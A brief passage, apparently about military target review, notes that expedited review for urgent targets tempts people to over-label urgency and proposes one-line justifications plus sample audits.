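When urgent targets get less review, people are tempted to call more targets urgent. Commanders could require a one-line reason for each urgent label, which would take a few seconds to write, and auditors could later check a sample to see whether those targets would have moved.
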